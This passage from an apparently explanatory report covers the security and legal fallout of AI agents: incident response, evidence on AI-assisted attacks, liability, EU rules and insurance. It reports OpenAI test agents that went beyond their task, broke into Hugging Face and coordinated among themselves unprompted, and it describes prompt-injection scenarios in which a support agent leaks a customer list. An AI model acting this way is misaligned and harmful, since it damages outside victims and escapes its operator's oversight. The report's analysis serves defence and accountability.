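*The suspected operator.* If an agent is still attacking outside systems, its operator may be the only one who can stop it. The manufacturer should send the operator the times, the addresses and the hashed list of credentials, and ask them to stop the agent and keep its logs. The message should ask whether the agent is theirs rather than assume it, because the account or computer may belong to another victim. If the operator is attacking deliberately, the message would only reveal how much the manufacturer knows, so the manufacturer should contact law enforcement and the hosting companies instead.

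*Restoration.* SANS recommends rebuilding machines from copies known to be clean, because the trail may be false and an investigator can't rely on it to find every change. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines, fixed the flaws in its dataset software and checked its published packages against their expected fingerprints. The manufacturer should bring back its purchasing agent last, with a new account and a low spending limit for the first week.

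### Evidence on deliberate attackers

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face. Criminals and governments also use agents, but the evidence of this is less complete.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to China had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for reconnaissance and intrusions against about 30 targets. A wiki entry, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, discusses this alongside a later case in which one person used two AI products to attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. By July 2026 the security company Sysdig had reported what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, according to Fortune (2026). These cases do not establish how often attackers manage such attacks.

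The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a broader view because organisations report incidents to it. On 24 November 2026 it described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software made for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC had seen no new weaknesses and thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. It also found the tools easy to detect, but warned that later ones might be harder to spot.

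Three weeks earlier, officials had said that AI was uncovering far more software flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible, because an agent can do a lot of damage with forgotten passwords and old flaws alone.

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 notices of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate was more than seven times higher. This is strong evidence that notices rose sharply, but weaker evidence that AI was involved, which people suspect in many of the cases. Notices can also rise faster than attacks, because hundreds of firms may each have to file one when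 a single vendor loses its customers' data, as Salesloft did.

On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI had already warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, the attack tool that the NCSC encountered most. The warnings support the NCSC's account of the timing, but they can't be used to estimate how many attacks would have happened without AI.

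The largest recent theft shows how hard it is to judge AI's contribution to an attack. In late October hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported that Binance's own investigation found months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal pointed out that the tool belonged to Binance. Segal considered this the only new element and said the attackers could have done everything else without AI.

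If Segal is right, counting the theft as an "AI attack" hides its main lesson. Binance's tool seems to have been a confused deputy, a weakness that better detection of attackers' agents would not have addressed. A firm would do more to prevent such a theft by limiting what its own agents can reach.

### Whether the threat is new or only faster

Many specialists think that agents mostly carry out familiar attacks faster and at lower cost. The NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to fundamentally change their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Elastic maps the steps of the Hugging Face intrusion to existing detection rules, although it sells those rules. noze points to three ordinary mistakes that made the intrusion much worse: the shared account with too many permissions, a signing key kept where a compromised program could read it, and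 a working network key left on a server.

Other evidence is harder to fit into this view. The agents found and used previously unknown flaws at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. They also organised themselves without anyone telling them to. OpenAI describes some agents looking for credentials, others looking for flaws and others coordinating the work. Investigators from Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR, who worked at OpenAI but were not paid by it, also concluded that the agents had coordinated through a shared message board. Human gangs divide up work too, but here the operator didn't know that its agents had formed a group. In the UK test incident, agents likewise used what earlier ones had left behind.

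The NCSC's position seemed to shift within a week, but its November post was about attacks on real organisations and its December post was about a test of what models can do. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC wrote of "a significant step up in cyber capability", after two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK AI Security Institute. That exercise contained no deliberately planted flaw. Criminals may not have the two models yet, but OpenAI expects many others, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

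An agent can also work fast enough to make practical use of routes that a security team had dismissed as too laborious for an attacker. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* points out that a person might try five ways into a system, while an agent tries 500.

The two views lead to different priorities.

| If attacks are mainly faster | If agents also behave in new ways |
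|---|---|
| Fix known flaws within hours | Assume some flaws are unknown, and limit what each machine can reach |
| Remove old accounts, keys and excess permissions | Take services off the internet if they don't need to be there |
| Have someone on call at night and at weekends | Look for several accounts working towards one goal |
| Let software isolate a machine automatically | Plant decoys that no legitimate user would touch |
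| Use the detection rules that already exist | Monitor one's own agents for contact with other agents |

The manufacturer should start with the left-hand column. It covers nearly everything the NCSC has seen in real attacks, and it would have helped Hugging Face too. The agents got in through unknown flaws, but they needed an account with too many permissions to gain control of several clusters. But quick fixes conflict with the 24-hour delay on new software releases, so whoever approves urgent exceptions will have more decisions to make.

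Of the measures in the right-hand column, decoys and tighter limits on each machine are worth adding early because they also work against human intruders. Looking for coordination between accounts takes more skill and produces more false alarms, so a small firm could reasonably leave it to a security provider.

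## Determining who is answerable and what the law requires

Suppose the manufacturer gives its bearing supplier the names and addresses of 2,000 customers so that the supplier can ship spare parts directly to them. The supplier's support agent, which a software vendor built using another company's model, reads an email with a hidden instruction and sends the whole list to an attacker. Nobody can sue the agent, which has no money and no legal personality, but the manufacturer, the supplier, the software vendor, the model company and the attacker might each have to answer for the damage.

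### Who could have to pay for the leak

| Possible bearer | Main legal grounds | What a claimant would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Hacking and data-theft laws | Who the attacker was, and that they meant to get the data |
| Supplier, as operator | Data-protection law, its contract with the manufacturer, negligence | A breach of the rules, the contract or reasonable care, and harm that resulted |
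| Agent vendor | Its contract with the supplier, negligence | A broken promise or careless design that led to the leak |
| Model developer | Its contract with the vendor, negligence | The same, for the model itself |
| Manufacturer, as the supplier's customer | Data-protection law | That it broke its own duties over the data, and harm that resulted |

The case against the attacker is legally the simplest, since whoever wrote the instruction clearly wanted the data. But it often does the victims little good, because they have to find the attacker first.

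In the EU, the 2,000 people would probably rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Here the manufacturer is the controller and the supplier is probably its processor. A 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency (case C-340/21), helps the claimants. The court ruled that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate, although a leak does not by itself prove poor security. It also accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as harm.

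The supplier would have to explain why a support agent could export the whole list. It would be in a much better position if the agent could open only one record per enquiry. The manufacturer would have to show that it had checked the supplier and sent only the data needed for shipping. If both firms are at fault, each affected person can claim the full amount from either firm, and the firm that pays can recover the other's share. The manufacturer may therefore have to pay first for a mistake that was mostly the supplier's.

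An operator is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its software. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a passenger relied on a chatbot's wrong statement about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but the argument would probably fail elsewhere too.

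The vendor's liability depends mainly on its contract with the supplier, which often caps compensation at a year's fees. A supplier that pays $50 a month could then recover at most $600. People outside the contract could sue the vendor for negligence, for example because the agent came with export rights switched on. They would have to show that the vendor owed them a duty of care, and many US courts reject such claims when the loss is purely financial.

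The developer is the hardest party to hold liable. All current models follow some injected instructions, so one failure is weak evidence of carelessness. The case would be stronger against a developer that had hidden bad test results. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets people claim for defects without proving carelessness. It covers injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data, so a customer might have a claim if the agent had deleted their family photographs. A breach of privacy alone is not enough, so the directive would not help here.

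The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. Claimants rely on state laws and negligence, and in federal court they must show concrete harm, which is difficult if nobody has misused the addresses. No court seems to have decided how to divide the cost of a leak caused by prompt injection, so this analysis applies older rules to a new kind of case.

### When an agent's agreement binds its principal

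American law recognised contracts formed by software before language models existed. Ohio's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, published by the legal database Trellis, lets two firms' programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. It leaves the contract's terms to ordinary contract law. Every state except New York has adopted a version of the uniform act. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, which applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

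Neither act settles what happens when an agent goes beyond its limits. The law of agency deals with this for human representatives, but strictly doesn't apply to programs. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Courts could still borrow the idea of apparent authority, under which a firm is bound by what it led the other side to believe. Suppose the manufacturer tells a supplier that its agent can order up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 without telling the supplier. An order for $16,000 would probably bind the manufacturer, though probably not if the supplier had received notice of the new limit. The manufacturer could also bind itself later by keeping the servers and paying for them.

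The best-known decision on a contract between two programs is Singapore's Quoine v. B2C2 (2020). A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading software to sell one currency for about 250 times its market price. The exchange reversed the trades the next day, arguing that they were an obvious mistake. The Court of Appeal asked what the seller's programmer had known or believed when he wrote the software, because the software itself had no knowledge or beliefs. It found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, so the trades stood and the exchange had broken its contract by reversing them. One judge disagreed and would have asked what a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have thought.

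Unlike that software, a language model can give different outputs for the same input, so its developer's beliefs may reveal little about a particular deal, and it is unclear how the Singapore test would apply.

UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's trade-law commission, has published a newer set of rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, with a guide. The Model Law is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. Kern argues that the commission's earlier texts on electronic commerce did not address autonomous actions by AI. Under the Model Law, the parties can agree a procedure for deciding who an agent's action is attributed to. Without one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if a vendor runs it. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the agent, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The attribution stands even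 if the result was unexpected.

An optional article softens this rule. The other side can't rely on an action if the agent's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. According to the guide, the article can cover outside interference as well as errors, so it could apply to prompt injection. The table applies the article to the manufacturer's purchasing agent, assuming the country has enacted it and the firms haven't agreed otherwise.

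| What happened | Can the supplier insist on the order? |
|---|---|
| The agent pays 8% too much for no clear reason | Probably, because the supplier had no reason to notice |
| The supplier hid an instruction in its quotation, which caused the order | No, because it knew |
| A stranger planted the instruction, and the price is 8% too high | Probably, if the supplier is innocent |
| The agent orders 60,000 bearings instead of the usual 600 | Probably not, because the supplier should have asked |

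UNCITRAL keeps this separate from liability. Even if an order counts as the manufacturer's, other law governs whether the manufacturer can cancel it for mistake or claim against its vendor. Partners can avoid much of the uncertainty by agreeing, as in the bearing agreement, that only a record signed by both ordering systems counts as an order. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms for this kind of trade, but it is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not approved.

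### Legal duties and their dates

Several EU laws can apply to the same agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the AI Act, the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive, among others. These laws can also apply to companies outside the EU that do business there.

| Law | Who it applies to | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data | Secure the data, and report a risky leak to the regulator within 72 hours | 25 May 2018 |
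| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Keep a register of technology suppliers, put certain terms in their contracts and report major incidents | 17 January 2025 |
| AI Act, staff knowledge | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Help staff learn enough to work with them | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, disclosure | Suppliers of AI systems that deal directly with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
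| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Makers of software and connected devices | Report exploited flaws and severe security incidents within 24 hours | 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Compensate people for certain harm from defects | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers and users of AI for listed sensitive purposes or in certain regulated products | Manage risks, keep records and share information along the supply chain | 2 December 2027 for listed purposes, 2 August 2028 for products |

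The dates for high-risk systems come from an amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026. The dates for the other laws are those originally adopted, so a firm should check for later changes. In November 2025, for example, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting data breaches from 72 hours to 96. EU countries implement the Product Liability Directive through national laws, so the details vary by country.

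The AI Act doesn't define "AI agent", but the European Commission has confirmed that the Act covers agents, according to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), which uses "brokers" for "agents" in its title. The Commission describes its views on agents as preliminary. It also says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help decide whether the model counts as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the developer.

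The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the disclosure duty covers agents that interact directly with people. The duty would apply when the manufacturer's purchasing agent writes to a sales clerk, but it does not require the agent to disclose what it is to another firm's agent.

Most purchasing and support agents are not high-risk, but a company can make one high-risk by changing its purpose. For example, if the manufacturer uses a general office agent to rank job applicants, one of the listed sensitive purposes, it takes on the duties of the system's provider. Under the amendment, the original vendor must then hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and ways the agent fails, and give access for testing. The vendor is exempt from these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. Buyers should check for such a clause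 before using an agent for a new purpose.

Companies that supply a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the system's provider that sets out the information and help the provider will get. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The amendment made breaches of these supply-chain duties punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

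Firms that want to prepare early have few technical standards to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. A company with a complaint also needs to know which regulator to contact. The EU's AI Office is generally responsible when the same company makes both the agent and its model, according to the law firm Steptoe. National authorities deal with most other agents, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

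Reporting deadlines continue to run at weekends. Suppose the supplier discovers the leak of the customer list at 17:00 on a Friday and tells the manufacturer at 09:00 on Saturday. The manufacturer has until 09:00 on Tuesday to notify the data-protection regulator, and it can add missing details later. If the agent is software that the supplier installed, and attackers exploited a flaw in it, the vendor may also have to file its own report under the Cyber Resilience Act within 24 hours of learning about it. The Act may not cover an agent that runs entirely as an online service.

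Financial firms have less room to shift responsibility to a supplier. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank stays fully responsible for meeting its legal duties even when it uses a supplier's technology to do the work. US banks must tell their regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours of determining that it has happened. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that EU financial regulators have urged firms to move quickly on cyber risks from the most advanced AI. The regulators are asking firms to do existing work better and have not created a new duty.

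### Guidance that nobody has to follow

The four documents below are voluntary. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security advice, and the other three come from government bodies.

| Guidance | What it asks an organisation to do | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, six national cybersecurity agencies, May 2026 | Introduce agents cautiously, especially where a failure would have serious effects | Government and critical infrastructure |
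| *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore, January 2026 | Limit the risks beforehand, make named people accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly | Managers deciding who approves and supervises an agent |
| Concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), February 2026 | Comment on how to identify agents, grant them authority and record what they do | Teams that design login and access systems |
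| *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, OWASP, December 2025 | Check a system against ten risks, including hijacked goals, misused tools and insecure messages between agents | Developers and testers |

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued the first of these with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* calls it the first security guidance on agents coordinated among several governments. Forrester also presents its own framework for following the guidance, so it has a reason to stress the document's importance.

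The manufacturer could use Singapore's framework to decide who is accountable and OWASP's list to test the agent. NIST's concept paper contains questions instead of requirements, so a vendor can't meaningfully claim to comply with it.

Voluntary guidance can still matter in court. Hijacked goals, which include prompt injection, are at the top of OWASP's list, so the supplier whose agent leaked the customer list would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Following the guidance would help its defence but wouldn't guarantee success, because a court can decide that a whole industry has been careless. A contract can also make guidance binding between two firms, if it names the document and the version.

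### What the White House Accord commits its signatories to

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). It applies to companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, including whether they hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it. An independent board committee receives all their reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

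The White House announced deadlines after a meeting on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. By the same day, they are to announce how they will introduce the internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, but the companies only "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also reports January dates for the standards and the board reviews.

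The December deadline therefore applies only to six companies, not to the manufacturer, its suppliers or most agent vendors. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements, and customers can't sue to enforce it. If a company falsely told customers it had an auditor, US law on deceptive business practices might apply. A firm that buys agents built on these companies' models could ask in January who the auditor is, what the audit covers and whether customers can see the results. But such an audit, like a test of the model alone, would reveal little about a vendor's agent.

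### The Hugging Face intrusion, which nobody ordered

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI wanting them to. No court seems to have ruled on the intrusion, but existing rules on intent, negligence and contract would each cover a different part of it.

Hacking laws are hard to apply to intrusions by AI agents because they depend on what a person meant or knew. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. The agents' notes might show that they had gone beyond their task, but a court would look for knowledge or intent among people at OpenAI, who by the company's account learned of the intrusion only after it had ended. An employee who had noticed the attack on Saturday and let it continue would be in a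 very different legal position.

The appeals court's view in Amazon v. Perplexity that an agent is a tool does not fill this gap. That view helped Perplexity because its assistant ran on customers' computers. OpenAI ran its own agents, so the same reasoning could make OpenAI the one that entered Hugging Face's systems, but it would not show that OpenAI meant to enter them.

Negligence doesn't require intent, but Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and caused the damage through that failure. It could argue that an escape is foreseeable when a test asks capable agents to break into computers, and that OpenAI should have noticed sooner. OpenAI could answer that the agents used a flaw nobody knew about, though each published incident weakens that defence. Since the accord, a court could also treat the six companies' commitment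 to prevent unintended hacking as evidence of what a careful developer does.

Hugging Face might still recover little. Much of its loss was probably staff time and the cost of rebuilding servers, and courts differ on whether a negligence claim covers such losses when nothing is physically damaged. A court could also reduce the award because of Hugging Face's own mistakes, such as the shared account with too many permissions.

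A contract claim could succeed without proof of intent or carelessness, since a firm that breaks its promise is usually liable whatever the reason. If an agent opened an account and accepted the website's terms, the rules on automated contracts might bind OpenAI to them. OpenAI would reply that it was using the agents to run a test, not to open accounts. If the agents used a stranger's account, that account would not give the website a contract with OpenAI, and its owner would be another victim. Website terms also often exclude or limit compensation.

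A company whose systems are broken into also has legal duties. If the intruder reads personal data the company held, the GDPR's reporting rules apply to the company, whether the intruder was a person or an agent.

### Strict liability, fault and insurance

Under strict liability, an operator pays for the harm its agent causes, however careful it was. Under fault-based liability, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a leak from the supplier's agent would cost other people $2 million, and there is a 1% chance of one each year. A filter on outgoing messages costs $15,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.2%. The expected saving is

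$$(0.01 - 0.002) \times 2{,}000{,}000 = 16{,}000$$

dollars a year, so the filter is worth buying. But half of the victims might fail to prove fault because the supplier holds the logs. Without the filter, the supplier would then expect to pay only $10,000 a year under a fault rule, and it would save money by not buying it. Strict liability would make it bear the full cost, so it would buy the filter. It would also pay for the leaks that still occur, which cost an average of $4,000 a year and would otherwise fall on the victims.

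Critics reply that strict liability would discourage firms, especially small ones, from using useful agents, and would make victims careless. The manufacturer might send the supplier more data than necessary if it knew the supplier would always pay. Courts can discourage this by reducing awards to careless victims. It is also hard to decide who should be strictly liable when the supplier runs the agent but the vendor controls its updates. If the law held only the supplier liable, the vendor would have less reason to fix the design.

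Fault-based liability rewards precautions and lets the standard of care change as defences improve. But claims are hard to prove, because an outsider can't easily show what an agent read, why it acted or which setting would have stopped it. The law can shift part of the burden of proof, as the GDPR does for security. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume some causal links, but withdrew it in 2025.

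The case for strict liability is strongest when the victim never chose to deal with the agent, as with Hugging Face. Partners can divide the risk in a contract and check each other's controls, so a fault rule combined with access to the logs may be enough. Neither rule helps much when many agents cause harm together, such as a sudden price swing that no single firm caused. Reid and colleagues describe some risks as falling to no existing actor, and a court may have nobody suitable to hold liable for those.

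Insurance doesn't replace either rule, since a liability policy pays only when the insured firm is liable. But it does make a small firm more likely to be able to pay a $2 million claim. Supporters say insurers will also demand better controls and charge careless operators more. Insurers may not yet know enough to do this well, because they have few past claims to learn from and agents change every few months.

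Shared models also make risk harder for insurers to spread. If an insurer covers 1,000 firms and each has an independent 1% chance of a leak each year, it can expect about ten claims a year. If all 1,000 use the same model, one new injection could produce hundreds of claims in a week after years with hardly any. Some insurers have responded by limiting cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The manufacturer should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers orders its agent places by mistake, data the agent leaks after an injection, and damage the agent does to a stranger.
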